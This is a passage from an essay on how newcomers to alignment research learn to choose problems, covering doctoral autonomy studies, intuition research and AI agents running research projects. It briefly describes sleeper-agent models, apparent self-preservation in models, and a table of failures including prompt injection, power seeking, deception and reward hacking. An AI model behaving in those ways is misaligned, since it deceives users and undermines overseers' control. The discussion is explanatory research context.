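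Even if exploring did help their careers, the study doesn't show how the students learned to do it. They had all got into art school, so they could presumably draw quite well already. They could equally have learned technique first and started looking for problems later, or looked for problems from the beginning. Sawyer has since interviewed art and design professors, and he reports that the best of them teach students to work in this exploratory way. That suggests people can learn it, though he doesn't compare their students with anyone else's.

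The students also explored within an assignment, in which someone else had chosen the objects, the materials, the time limit and the kind of picture. Hamming similarly found a better problem within a job he had been given, and a newcomer could do the same with a set problem by spending the first few days looking for a more interesting version of it. The study therefore supports setting loosely scoped problems more than setting none.

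### What carries over to research

The classroom studies are most informative about generating problems. Posing tasks reward students for producing many problems and for seeing the structure of a situation. Teachers have some techniques for improving these skills, such as "what if not", in which students list the features of a problem and ask what would happen if each were different. With the dot pattern, they could ask what happens if there are four rows, or if each row grows by two dots.

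Entry 2.18 does the same to a published study by changing the model. The graduate could easily continue the series by changing the sentence to mention three people, using a chat-trained model, or looking at a language with a different word order. Ran and colleagues found that posing practice had larger effects when students worked from example problems, so a list like Nanda's might provide useful examples even for someone who plans to work on her own questions.

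The studies contain much less about evaluating problems. Of the 26 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, only four included a discussion of what makes a problem good, and only five had participants evaluate problems that they or others had posed. Nine of the interventions lasted less than a day. A student who writes a dull question about dots has spent only a minute on it, so she never has to decide whether to give up on a problem after three months of work.

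The scoring also leaves out importance. *A Qualitative Meta-Analysis of Assessment Frameworks of Mathematical Problem-Posing Skills* compares how 25 studies marked the problems people posed. The common criteria include whether a problem is solvable, clearly written, open to several solutions and generalisable. None of the criteria it lists is whether the answer would be worth having. In Cai's study, one student asked why Mr Miller wanted to assign homework, and Cai reasonably classed this as non-mathematical. A researcher has to ask the equivalent question about her own project. With "what if not", the graduate could produce dozens of variations on entry 2.18 in an hour, but she would still need another way to decide whether any deserved a month of her time.

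## Evidence from doctoral training on who chooses the topic

The PhD is probably the closest well-studied parallel to research mentorship in alignment. A doctoral student who chooses a dull topic can lose years, unlike a pupil in a problem-posing study. Supervisors differ a good deal in how much of the choice they leave to the student, so researchers can compare what happens to the students later. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of Japanese life scientists by Sotaro Shibayama and his colleagues.

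### How much doctoral students choose

Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021), in *Early career training and development of academic independence*, cite an international survey that asked academics about their doctoral training:

| | Chose their own topic | Had intensive guidance from faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 60% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 64% | 23% |
| United States | 85% | 70% |
| Average of 22 countries | 65% | 47% |

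The two shares add up to 155%, so at least 55% of the Americans must have had both. A supervisor can therefore let the student choose the topic and still stay closely involved, as those who favor having students choose under a mentor's correction recommend.

"Choosing a topic" could mean anything from inventing one to accepting a suggestion, so Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama asked more detailed questions. In 2018, they surveyed life scientists who had earned PhDs between 1995 and 2011, and analysed responses from the 188 who had gone on to supervise students. Each scientist rated how much responsibility they had as a doctoral student for setting the research subject, forming the hypothesis, planning experiments, performing them and writing the paper. 46% recalled having major responsibility for the subject, compared with 68% for the hypothesis and 71% for the writing.

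Even 46% may be too high. The scientists said they had more responsibility as students than they now give their own students, and Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama attribute the difference to bias in how people see their own training.

### What happened to students who had more say

Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama grouped setting the subject, forming the hypothesis and writing as "upstream" work. Scientists who had major responsibility for all of it during the PhD were 37% more likely to have become associate professors than those who had none, and 8.2% more likely to have become full professors. Both figures are presumably percentage points, since they are marginal effects from a regression. Neither responsibility for planning and performing experiments nor responsibility as a postdoc made a clear difference to promotion.

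This gives some support for practising selection early. However, the graduate who takes entry 2.18 can still write the paper, so she would get part of the upstream experience from an assigned problem. Responsibility for the subject predicted promotion when the researchers tested it alone, but students who choose their own subject probably also form their own hypotheses, so it is hard to tell which experience mattered.

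Promotion is also a poor measure of how well someone chooses problems. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama's other outcome, whether a scientist had published an original paper in the last five years, is slightly better. They counted a paper as original if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Upstream responsibility during the PhD didn't clearly predict this outcome, but scientists whose doctoral topics had been up to date, unorthodox in method or interdisciplinary were 67% more likely to have published an original paper than those with conventional topics.

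Some of these students got their unconventional topics from their supervisors. If such topics make people more original, a mentor might help a newcomer more by setting an unusual problem than by letting her pick an ordinary one. But someone who trains between two disciplines may stay there and keep citing unusual pairs of journals without getting better at finding problems.

### Why supervisors assign problems

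*Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019) studied 162 supervisors and their 791 PhD students in Japanese life science laboratories. It found that autonomy improved students' long-term performance but reduced their short-term performance.

The explanation is division of labour. A laboratory works efficiently if experienced people decide what to do and novices run the experiments. When a novice makes the decisions, the laboratory loses some efficiency, but she learns more. Her supervisor shares the loss because he is a co-author on most of the papers she writes in his laboratory, and he generally gains nothing from the better papers she writes ten years later. He therefore has a reason to assign her a problem even if she would be better off choosing one.

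Supervisors can sometimes make up for this loss through students' labour or the reputation that successful former students bring them. According to Shibayama, this typically happens when students explore only a limited range of topics, which makes their work less original. Supervisors may therefore let students run their own projects while keeping those projects close to the supervisors' interests.

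Wang and Shibayama (2022) give some idea of the size of the trade-off in *Mentorship and creativity*, a related study of 143 professors and 685 students. They asked the professors what role their students played in choosing the topic, forming hypotheses, planning experiments, analysing data and writing. They scored each part 0 for no role, 0.5 for a supporting role and 1 for the main role, and averaged the scores to measure autonomy. Students with the main role in all five parts published roughly 20% fewer papers during the PhD than students with no role in any, and roughly 5% more per year once they had faculty jobs. Both differences are in the direction Shibayama describes, but they are small enough to be due to chance.

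Alignment mentors often have similar incentives. Perez's criteria for collaborators put 70% of the weight on implementing ideas quickly and getting them to work, which makes sense if he wants the current project to succeed. This is a reason to slightly discount mentors' preference for set problems when they supervise the work themselves. These incentives don't explain Nanda's list nearly as well, because he had little to gain from strangers working through it.

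Supervisors may also simply train students the way they were trained. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama found that supervisors who had major responsibility for their own doctoral subject were 27% more likely to give a student major responsibility than those who had none. The student's field explained at most 6% of the variation in how much responsibility students had, so a laboratory's customs probably matter more than the needs of the discipline.

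An opinion piece on the Node, a community site for biologists, argues that students can explore only if their supervisor has the time, money and open-mindedness to support side projects. It proposes giving small research grants directly to students. Money is less of an obstacle for the graduate, who can run many of her experiments on small models, but she would still need some of her mentor's time.

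### What apprentices learn from masters

Students might also learn to choose problems by working beside someone who does it well. For a study published in 1977, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed Nobel laureates, many of whom had trained under other laureates. According to Wang and Shibayama's summary, these scientists thought the most important things they learned from their masters were standards of performance, scientific taste, styles of work and self-confidence, rather than subject knowledge or the latest techniques.

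This counts against the view that researchers mainly carry knowledge of the field from one project to the next. But future laureates may have picked up knowledge so easily that they hardly noticed learning it. Eminent scientists can also choose the most promising apprentices, and promising apprentices seek them out, so many of the laureates might have done outstanding work under somebody else.

A student may learn to judge problems as her mentor does without choosing her own. Wang and Shibayama suggest that creative mentors set more challenging problems, and that students who work on them learn which problems deserve the effort. If so, entry 2.18 might teach the graduate more when a mentor assigns it and discusses it with her than when she finds it in a table.

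Wang and Shibayama tested whether creativity passes from mentor to student, measuring it as the share of a person's papers that cite a new combination of journals. They found no clear relationship between mentors' and students' shares during the PhD. Once the students had faculty jobs, though, those whose mentors' share was 10 percentage points higher had a share about 3 points higher. This relationship was clear only among students who'd had a lot of autonomy.

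The same regression can also indicate when autonomy helps. Let $m$ be the mentor's share of novel papers and $\Delta a$ the increase in the student's autonomy. The predicted change in the student's own later share is

$$(1.023m - 0.153)\,\Delta a.$$

The table applies this to a one-standard-deviation increase in autonomy (0.284). For comparison, the former students' average share was 11.7%.

| Mentor's share of novel papers | Predicted change in the student's later share |
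|---|---|
| 0% | −4.3 percentage points |
| 10% | −1.4 |
| 20% | +1.5 |
| 30% | +4.4 |

Autonomy was associated with more novel work only when the mentor's share was above about 15%, and the average mentor's share was about 9%. Under a typical mentor, students with more freedom later did slightly less novel work. This is consistent with the view that newcomers should choose problems with help from someone who chooses well, and it gives them little reason to choose without such help.

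But the estimates are very imprecise. The coefficient of 1.023 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 2.0, so the true threshold could be far from 15%. When Wang and Shibayama used 110 former students' accounts of their autonomy instead of the professors' accounts, the long-term relationship was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

Professors' and students' ratings of who set the topic also hardly agreed, with a correlation of only 0.17. The professors had described their students in general, which explains some of the disagreement, but supervisors and students may also remember the same conversation differently. A student may feel she chose a topic that her supervisor believes he suggested. The effect of who chose the topic will be hard to measure in any study that relies on such ratings.

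### How far to move from the mentor's work, and when

Students can avoid some of this problem if researchers look at what they worked on instead of asking who chose it. Wang and Shibayama compared the set of works a student cited during the PhD, $A$, with the set her mentor had cited before she started, $B$. They defined exploration as

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}.$$

If a student cites 100 works and her mentor had already cited 16 of them, her exploration score is 0.84, about the average. Students who explored more did more novel work during the PhD and later. The long-term effect was modest, since one standard deviation more exploration added about 1.5 percentage points to the share of novel papers.

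In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) analysed over 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They grouped each pair's papers into topics by which papers other researchers cited together, then measured how far the mentee's work was from the mentor's. Mentees who moved a moderate distance had the highest long-term citation impact, while those who stayed very close or moved very far did worse.

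The most successful mentees often began in their mentors' secondary areas, where the mentors had published but did not focus, and later developed topics of their own. If the graduate's mentor works mainly on circuits but has written a paper or two on how chatbots respond to pressure, she might do well to start with the chatbot topic. Her mentor would know the area, and she would have more room to find questions he hasn't already considered. But this pattern could also arise because able students tend to choose moderately distant topics, even if the distance itself doesn't help them.

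Results from France are more mixed. In *The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021) used software to compare the thesis abstracts of science and engineering students with their supervisors' publications. In the later version, *Research independence* (2024), students whose work was less similar to their supervisor's were more likely to start an academic career. Those who did so published more articles but received fewer citations.

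In computer science, the field closest to most alignment research, *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) reports that researchers who became highly independent after the PhD had written 49% of their doctoral papers with their adviser, compared with 69% for those who remained the least independent. This is only weak evidence about choosing topics, because either co-author could have thought of the question.

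Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, studied how long people spend on a topic and what they do in that time. They surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about their training and traced their publications for 15 years after the PhD. The novelty of scientists' work rose with the time they had spent on their first topic, but only up to a point. Those who stayed too long were less likely to make novel discoveries even after they moved to other topics. Mattsson and Shibayama's explanation is that these scientists had run out of new things to learn and become locked in.

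They also divided the time into phases. Time spent identifying and formulating the research question was associated with more novel work later, while time spent producing results was associated with less novel work. Both associations lasted more than ten years after the scientists had changed topics. Mattsson and Shibayama conclude that searching for a question by trial and error builds creative skills that people can use on other topics.

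This is among the most direct evidence that practice at selection carries over to new problems. It also counts against the idea that practice at execution directly trains selection, because students who spent more time producing results should then have tended to make better choices later. Still, people who enjoy looking for questions may spend longer on it as students and also write more unusual papers throughout their careers. Slow experiments could produce a similar pattern if scientists in fields where results take years have less time to look for questions at every career stage.

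### Whether freedom or ability makes the difference

Supervisors may give more freedom to students who already seem likely to succeed. Suppose half of all students are especially able, and 40% of the able students win promotion, compared with 20% of the others, regardless of who chooses their topics. If supervisors let 70% of the able students and 30% of the others choose, then 34% of the students who chose will win promotion, compared with 26% of those who didn't. This difference of 8 percentage points is about the same as the one Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama found for full professors, even though choosing has no effect in this example.

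Their 37-point difference for associate professors is harder to explain this way, because with the same tendency to favour able students, ability would have to raise the chance of promotion by more than 90 points. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama also controlled for how much each scientist had published before the PhD, and this hardly changed the result. But publications are an imperfect measure of promise, and successful scientists may remember having been more in charge than they were.

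Japan's system reduces the problem somewhat because students often join a laboratory as undergraduates, before they or the professor know how good they will be at research. In a survey by Wang and Shibayama, 86% of students said they chose a laboratory for its research area and 23% for its research performance. Wang and Shibayama also measured autonomy for each professor, not each student, so their results can't come from professors giving more freedom to the better students within a laboratory.

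Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama could study only scientists who had stayed in academia, which could also bias their results. Of the roughly 1,550 Japanese graduates they identified, only 38% were in academic jobs in 2017. In a hypothetical case, 100 students choose their own topics, 40 stay in academia and 20 of those become associate professors. Another 100 work on assigned topics, 60 stay and 24 of those become associate professors. Choosing looks better among those who stayed, by 50% to 40%, even though it produced fewer associate professors overall. The French results make this less worrying, since the more independent students there were more likely to start an academic career.

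The Japanese studies aren't entirely separate evidence. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama's survey had 270 respondents, the same number as Mattsson and Shibayama's, so both probably use the same scientists. A peculiarity of that group or its questionnaire could affect both results.

Even if freedom does cause these outcomes, none of them measures importance. A paper can be the first to cite two particular journals together and still answer an unimportant question. Researchers can also earn many citations by working on a fashionable topic, as circuit analysis once was. Someone who wants to make AI safer could publish novel, well-cited papers for a whole career and still choose problems poorly.

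### Years in a PhD and months in a fellowship

A Japanese PhD normally takes three years after a two-year master's, while the MATS programme described earlier lasted ten weeks. If the graduate needs two months to find a good topic of her own, she uses about 6% of a three-year PhD but nearly 90% of a ten-week programme, which would leave her no time to recover from a bad choice. *Research Methodology*, a guide for new research students, recommends working on the supervisor's problem for a dissertation of six to eight months, but says many supervisors let PhD students choose their own problem within a suggested topic.

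Short programmes also make it harder to see the benefits of letting scholars choose their own problems. If Shibayama is right, students with more autonomy do worse at first and better later. Organisers who judge scholars by what they produce within a few months would see only the weaker early results, and might conclude that assigning problems works better.

However, a few months is probably too short to cause the lock-in that Mattsson and Shibayama describe. They found that some time on a first topic helped, so the graduate has little reason to fear ten weeks on entry 2.18. She has more reason to worry if she keeps taking problems from the same mentor and after three years has spent hardly any time forming questions. By then her training would resemble that of the doctoral students who mostly produced results.

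Learning to work independently may continue well after either kind of training. Asia Research News' *Why researcher independence doesn’t start or end with a PhD* (2026) describes a study in which six education researchers drew their careers as rivers, with bends and rapids marking important moments. They described slow, uneven progress and said that experiences such as rejections, job searches, mentoring and reviewing other people's work had mattered. Six people's accounts of themselves can't establish what causes independence. But a ten-week programme could easily have scholars review one another's proposals, which would let them practise judging problems while still working on the ones their mentors had set.

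## Whether feedback can teach which problems matter

A newcomer who reviews proposals or rates ideas gets better at it only if she finds out whether her judgments were right. When the graduate runs an experiment for entry 2.18, she learns within hours whether a component does the same job in the Stanford models as in GPT-2 Small, but not whether anyone needed to know that. She could get a hundred clean results without getting better at judging which questions are worth answering.

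### What makes an intuition trustworthy

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should trust an experienced professional's intuition. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong. Klein had spent much of his studying people whose intuition works well, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree about a lot but agreed about most of it.

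They treat intuition as recognition. Something in a situation acts as a cue, the cue brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can work only under two conditions:

- **Valid cues:** what a person can observe now has a regular connection with how things turn out.
- **A chance to learn them:** the person has had enough practice, with good enough feedback, to pick up the connection.

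Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A fire captain in a skyscraper with unexpected structural damage doesn't meet the second, because he has never seen a fire like it.

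People can learn from uncertain cues. Poker players, for example, can develop real skill even though good bets often lose. But in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a wicked environment, experience can teach people the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected them and made his hunches seem right.

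People can't tell by introspection which kind of intuition they have. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. The training school's statistics indicated that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein therefore advise people to ignore how confident a judge feels and to ask whether the environment is predictable and whether the judge has had a chance to learn it.

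### Choosing experiments, judging tractability and judging importance

Tactical taste meets both conditions fairly well. A trained network stays the same from one experiment to the next, and feedback is quick. Some cues are misleading at first. If the graduate deletes an important component of the circuit in GPT-2 Small, for example, a later component partly compensates for the loss, so she might wrongly conclude that the deleted one hardly mattered. But she can discover this with a few more experiments, and she will then be suspicious of similar results.

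Even here, practice doesn't correct every mistake. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1969 experiment in which expert methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic studies. They relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the relevant rules. Perhaps practice hadn't corrected them because a study with too few cases still produces a result, and nobody tells the researcher that it was too small.

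Judging tractability is harder to learn because researchers usually need weeks or months to find out whether a problem was tractable, but some cues help. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez considers it a warning sign when an experiment takes more than a day to give a result, and a worse one when the first experiment needs a month of preparation. These cues are imperfect. He accepts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, may have taken many months of skilled work to give any results and was still worth doing.

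A researcher may also judge tractability well for some projects and badly for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Someone who has trained twenty probes can probably estimate how long another will take, but she may have little idea whether a new theory of agency will produce useful results.

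Feedback is much less likely to teach researchers to judge a problem's importance. How much a result will help make AI safer depends on how companies build AI systems years from now, which dangers turn out to be real, and whether anyone uses the result. Predicting this is similar to the long-term political forecasting that Philip Tetlock studied, in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, so no amount of practice would have helped. An alignment researcher's task may be somewhat easier, because she only has to compare problems and can ignore most of world history. She can also test her judgment on smaller questions that are answered sooner, such as whether other researchers will use her result within a year. But nobody has shown that the cues she relies on predict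 importance.

The graduate may not notice that she is guessing, because people who face a difficult question often answer an easier one without realising it. In Kahneman and Klein's example, people are told that Julie read fluently at the age of four and are asked to guess her final grades at university. Most people think of grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. The graduate could likewise ask herself whether a project would make AI safer, and instead judge whether it sounds clever or whether she knows how to start.

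Alignment could also be a wicked environment. Suppose newcomers choose a topic because it is popular. They cite one another, find mentors who work on it and get jobs. These rewards come quickly and look like evidence that they chose well, but they depend partly on how many others made the same choice. Less popular work may go unrewarded. A reader commenting on *The field of AI alignment* points out that if good work is illegible for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund and hard to persuade anyone else to fund them.

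### How one list of problems aged

Nanda's list from 2022 is an example of how slowly judgements of importance get tested. Much of the example concerns sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept.

| Date | Nanda's advice |
|---|---|
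| December 2022 | Introduces the list, and calls interpretability a young field full of low-hanging fruit |
| July 2024 | No longer recommends the list as a reliable source of problems, and notes that it doesn't discuss sparse autoencoders, one of the areas he now finds more interesting |
| September 2025 | Calls incremental work on sparse autoencoders a fad near its end, and advises against the toy-model work he once did himself |
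| December 2025 | Says he is pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering and has moved to a more pragmatic approach |

Nanda recommended the list for about 19 months. Someone who began in December 2022 and finished a problem every two weeks would have completed around 40 before he withdrew the recommendation. The list had become dated because it left out one topic, and about 14 months after the withdrawal, that topic lost much of its appeal for newcomers.

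She could have learned a good deal that lasted. Nanda's 2025 guide still counts several of the basic techniques as essential, including how to use a sparse autoencoder, though not how to train one. If she had learned his reasons as well as his entries, she would have known that models seem to store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely to deal with this, so she would have been well prepared for the work that came next. Nanda had also told her in 2022 that the small algorithmic problems were easier but less useful, and mainly good for practice.

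Other beliefs would have served a learner less well. In 2022, Nanda argued that nobody can tell from a sufficiently capable model's behaviour alone whether its helpfulness is sincere or deceptive, so researchers need to study its internals. A learner could easily have concluded that work on internals is always more important. His 2025 guide recommends starting by talking to the model, and describes a project on apparent self-preservation in leading models in which varying the prompts was enough to explain the behaviour. The two positions are compatible, because today's models may not be capable enough to hide the reasons for their behaviour. But a learner who had only worked on circuits might not have thought to try the simpler method.

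It would be unfair to conclude that Nanda chose badly in 2022, because hardly anyone had tried sparse autoencoders on language models when he wrote the list. A problem can be worth solving one year and not the next because others have solved it or the models have changed. That also makes it harder to learn which problems matter. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, which found that experts tend to do better when the things they judge stay the same. Unlike soil judges, AI researchers don't have this advantage. By the time a researcher learns which signs marked a problem as important in 2022, those signs may no longer be very useful.

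Nanda's later views are also only one expert's opinion, and he could change his mind again. After 33 months, a learner would know that he rated some areas lower than before, but she still wouldn't know which of them had made AI safer.

A long delay doesn't by itself prevent learning. A researcher who picks a project every month gets a verdict every month, once the first few years have passed. The trouble is that projects in the same area tend to rise and fall together. If the verdicts on $n$ projects have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth about as much as

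$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent verdicts for estimating how often she chooses well. With twelve projects on circuits and $\rho = 0.8$, that is only about 1.2. If she spreads twelve projects across different areas and $\rho$ falls to 0.2, it is about 3.8. Working through one category of a list therefore gives her a lot of practice with circuits and roughly one lesson about importance.

### The disagreement over Perez's choices

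Researchers get so little feedback from the world that they rely on feedback from each other. Perez describes two ways of choosing a project. Working top-down, he starts with a problem he wants to solve and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he follows a technique that seems to work before he has decided what it is useful for. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation, sends them to colleagues, and decides from their reactions whether to continue.

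For larger projects, he circulates a two-page plan. He says the most relevant criticism at that stage is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it succeeded completely. He could not have learned this from an experiment. He also says that for some conceptual work, researchers can get almost no empirical feedback on what to aim for. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of faulty model would be worth demonstrating before the team built its "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that survived safety training.

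One commenter on *How I select alignment research projects* told readers not to imitate Perez's approach. The commenter thought Perez starts from whatever seems quick and easy and pays attention to what other people are talking about, and called this "a recipe for very mediocre projects". The commenter argued that such projects would reliably lead to publications but change very little, because somebody else would probably have done something similar anyway.

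Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks some existing agendas are fairly promising but badly short of people, so someone who works fast could double the good work on one of them. He agrees that his approach is wrong if the existing agendas are poor or already get too much work. He guesses that the disagreement is partly about whether alignment is short of ideas or execution. He also sometimes works top-down, and gives the sleeper agents work as an example.

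Both of them can see Perez's papers, so their dispute is about what the papers are worth, not how well his experiments worked. Researchers who study skilled professionals usually identify the experts by asking their colleagues, but Kahneman and Klein say this requires that the colleagues agree, and evidence that their agreement reflects real success. Firefighters can say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain, but alignment researchers have no comparable way to tell whose choice of problems made AI safer, so a newcomer can't easily find out whose taste to copy.

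Perez thinks the bottom-up approach works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor provides a good direction or comments on theirs. He also advises most of them against running two projects at once. He estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project may contribute close to nothing, because keeping up with the code, papers and meetings takes most of that time. This advice is sensible for finishing projects, but it further limits how many choices a beginner can test. As a quicker alternative, he suggests writing a two-page version of another project and seeing whether it interests people.

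### How well researchers predict success

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested how well 171 neuroscientists could predict the results of studies. The neuroscientists saw pairs of abstracts, one real and one with altered findings, and picked the real one 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Language models picked it 81% of the time. The test did not measure whether the neuroscientists could judge which studies were worth running.

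Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, studied choices closer to those alignment researchers face. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to break its own rules, and asked which idea would score better on a set of benchmarks. They put this question to 25 experts and to a version of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, that they had trained on 6,000 other pairs and allowed to search for relevant papers.

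On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time and the trained system 64.4%. On all 1,585 test pairs, the system reached 77%. Untrained models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, although newer ones might. The experts' 48.9% matches 22 correct answers out of 45. If the comparison was that small, their true accuracy could easily have been between about 35% and 63%, but even 63% isn't impressive.

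These results are a useful test of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The system is very unlikely to have reached 77% unless the descriptions of the ideas contained valid cues, so the experts probably struggled because they had too little chance to learn those cues. Someone who completes one project a month would need 500 years to see 6,000 outcomes. She could see them much faster by reading descriptions of pairs of published methods, guessing which did better, and checking. At two minutes per pair, 6,000 pairs would take 200 hours, though people may not learn from such examples as well as a model does.

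However, the two ideas in each pair had the same goal, so neither the experts nor the system had to decide whether the goal mattered. Nobody could build the same training set for importance in alignment, because nobody has 6,000 pairs of problems and a record of which problem in each pair made AI safer. Developers could train a model on citations or experts' ratings instead, but it would learn what researchers cite or admire.

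Models may also be more consistent than people. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people judge the same information differently on different days. The graduate could make her ratings steadier by scoring each idea separately for importance, tractability and novelty and always combining the scores in the same way. This would not correct a mistaken idea of what matters.

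People also judge an idea differently once someone has tried it. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Reviewers in an earlier stage had preferred the model's ideas before anyone carried them out. After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, including excitement, and the model's lead disappeared.

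This study measured success by reviewers' opinions, so it still doesn't measure importance. But it suggests that people who only rate or criticise untried ideas will miss flaws that appear during the work, which supports Olah's warning that his exercises can't replace research. The missing feedback also takes a lot of work to get, since 43 verdicts required more than 4,300 hours of skilled labour.

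Citations over several years are perhaps the closest measure of importance that researchers have tested on a large scale. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) re-examined papers submitted in 2014 to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, the scores had no correlation with citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. The paper concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

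Filtering could explain part of this, as with a list of good problems. Citation counts also reflect fashion. Even so, the result suggests that people can learn to reject bad work well before they can rank good work, and the most useful criticism of Perez's plans likewise helps to reject bad projects. A mentor can show the graduate within an hour that a project would achieve little even if it succeeded. If three of her ideas survive that criticism, she may have to choose among them without ever learning which was the most important.

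## Whether newcomers still need execution skill when AI agents can run scoped projects

Nanda tells beginners to learn execution before problem selection, partly because they will need it for everything they do later. But AI agents now carry out many research projects once someone has specified them. These agents are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results for hours or days. If the graduate could hand entry 2.18 to an agent and read the results the next morning, she might have little reason to spend two weeks learning to do it herself.

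### When a benchmark defines success

Agents do best when somebody has already decided how to measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, to build agents that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models:

| Failure | What the model does |
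|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false |
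| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without signalling what it doesn't know |

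Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had found before trying again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

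$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}},$$

so raising a benchmark from 60% to 80% counted as 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives zero to a method that helps on two benchmarks and does nothing on a third. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65% in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

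For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities.

However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing or revising them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, the top scorer would typically land about 2.6 standard errors above its true value by luck alone. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. It is stronger evidence that testing many ideas quickly is valuable than that agents have better ideas than people.

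The agents also didn't have to understand the behaviour they were changing. They could reduce how often a model gives in to users without finding out whether the model still represents the right answer, which is what the graduate wanted to know.

### When people supply only the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no benchmark to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

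The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main weakness was deciding what to do with their ideas. The authors thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that nothing of the kind would work. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach.

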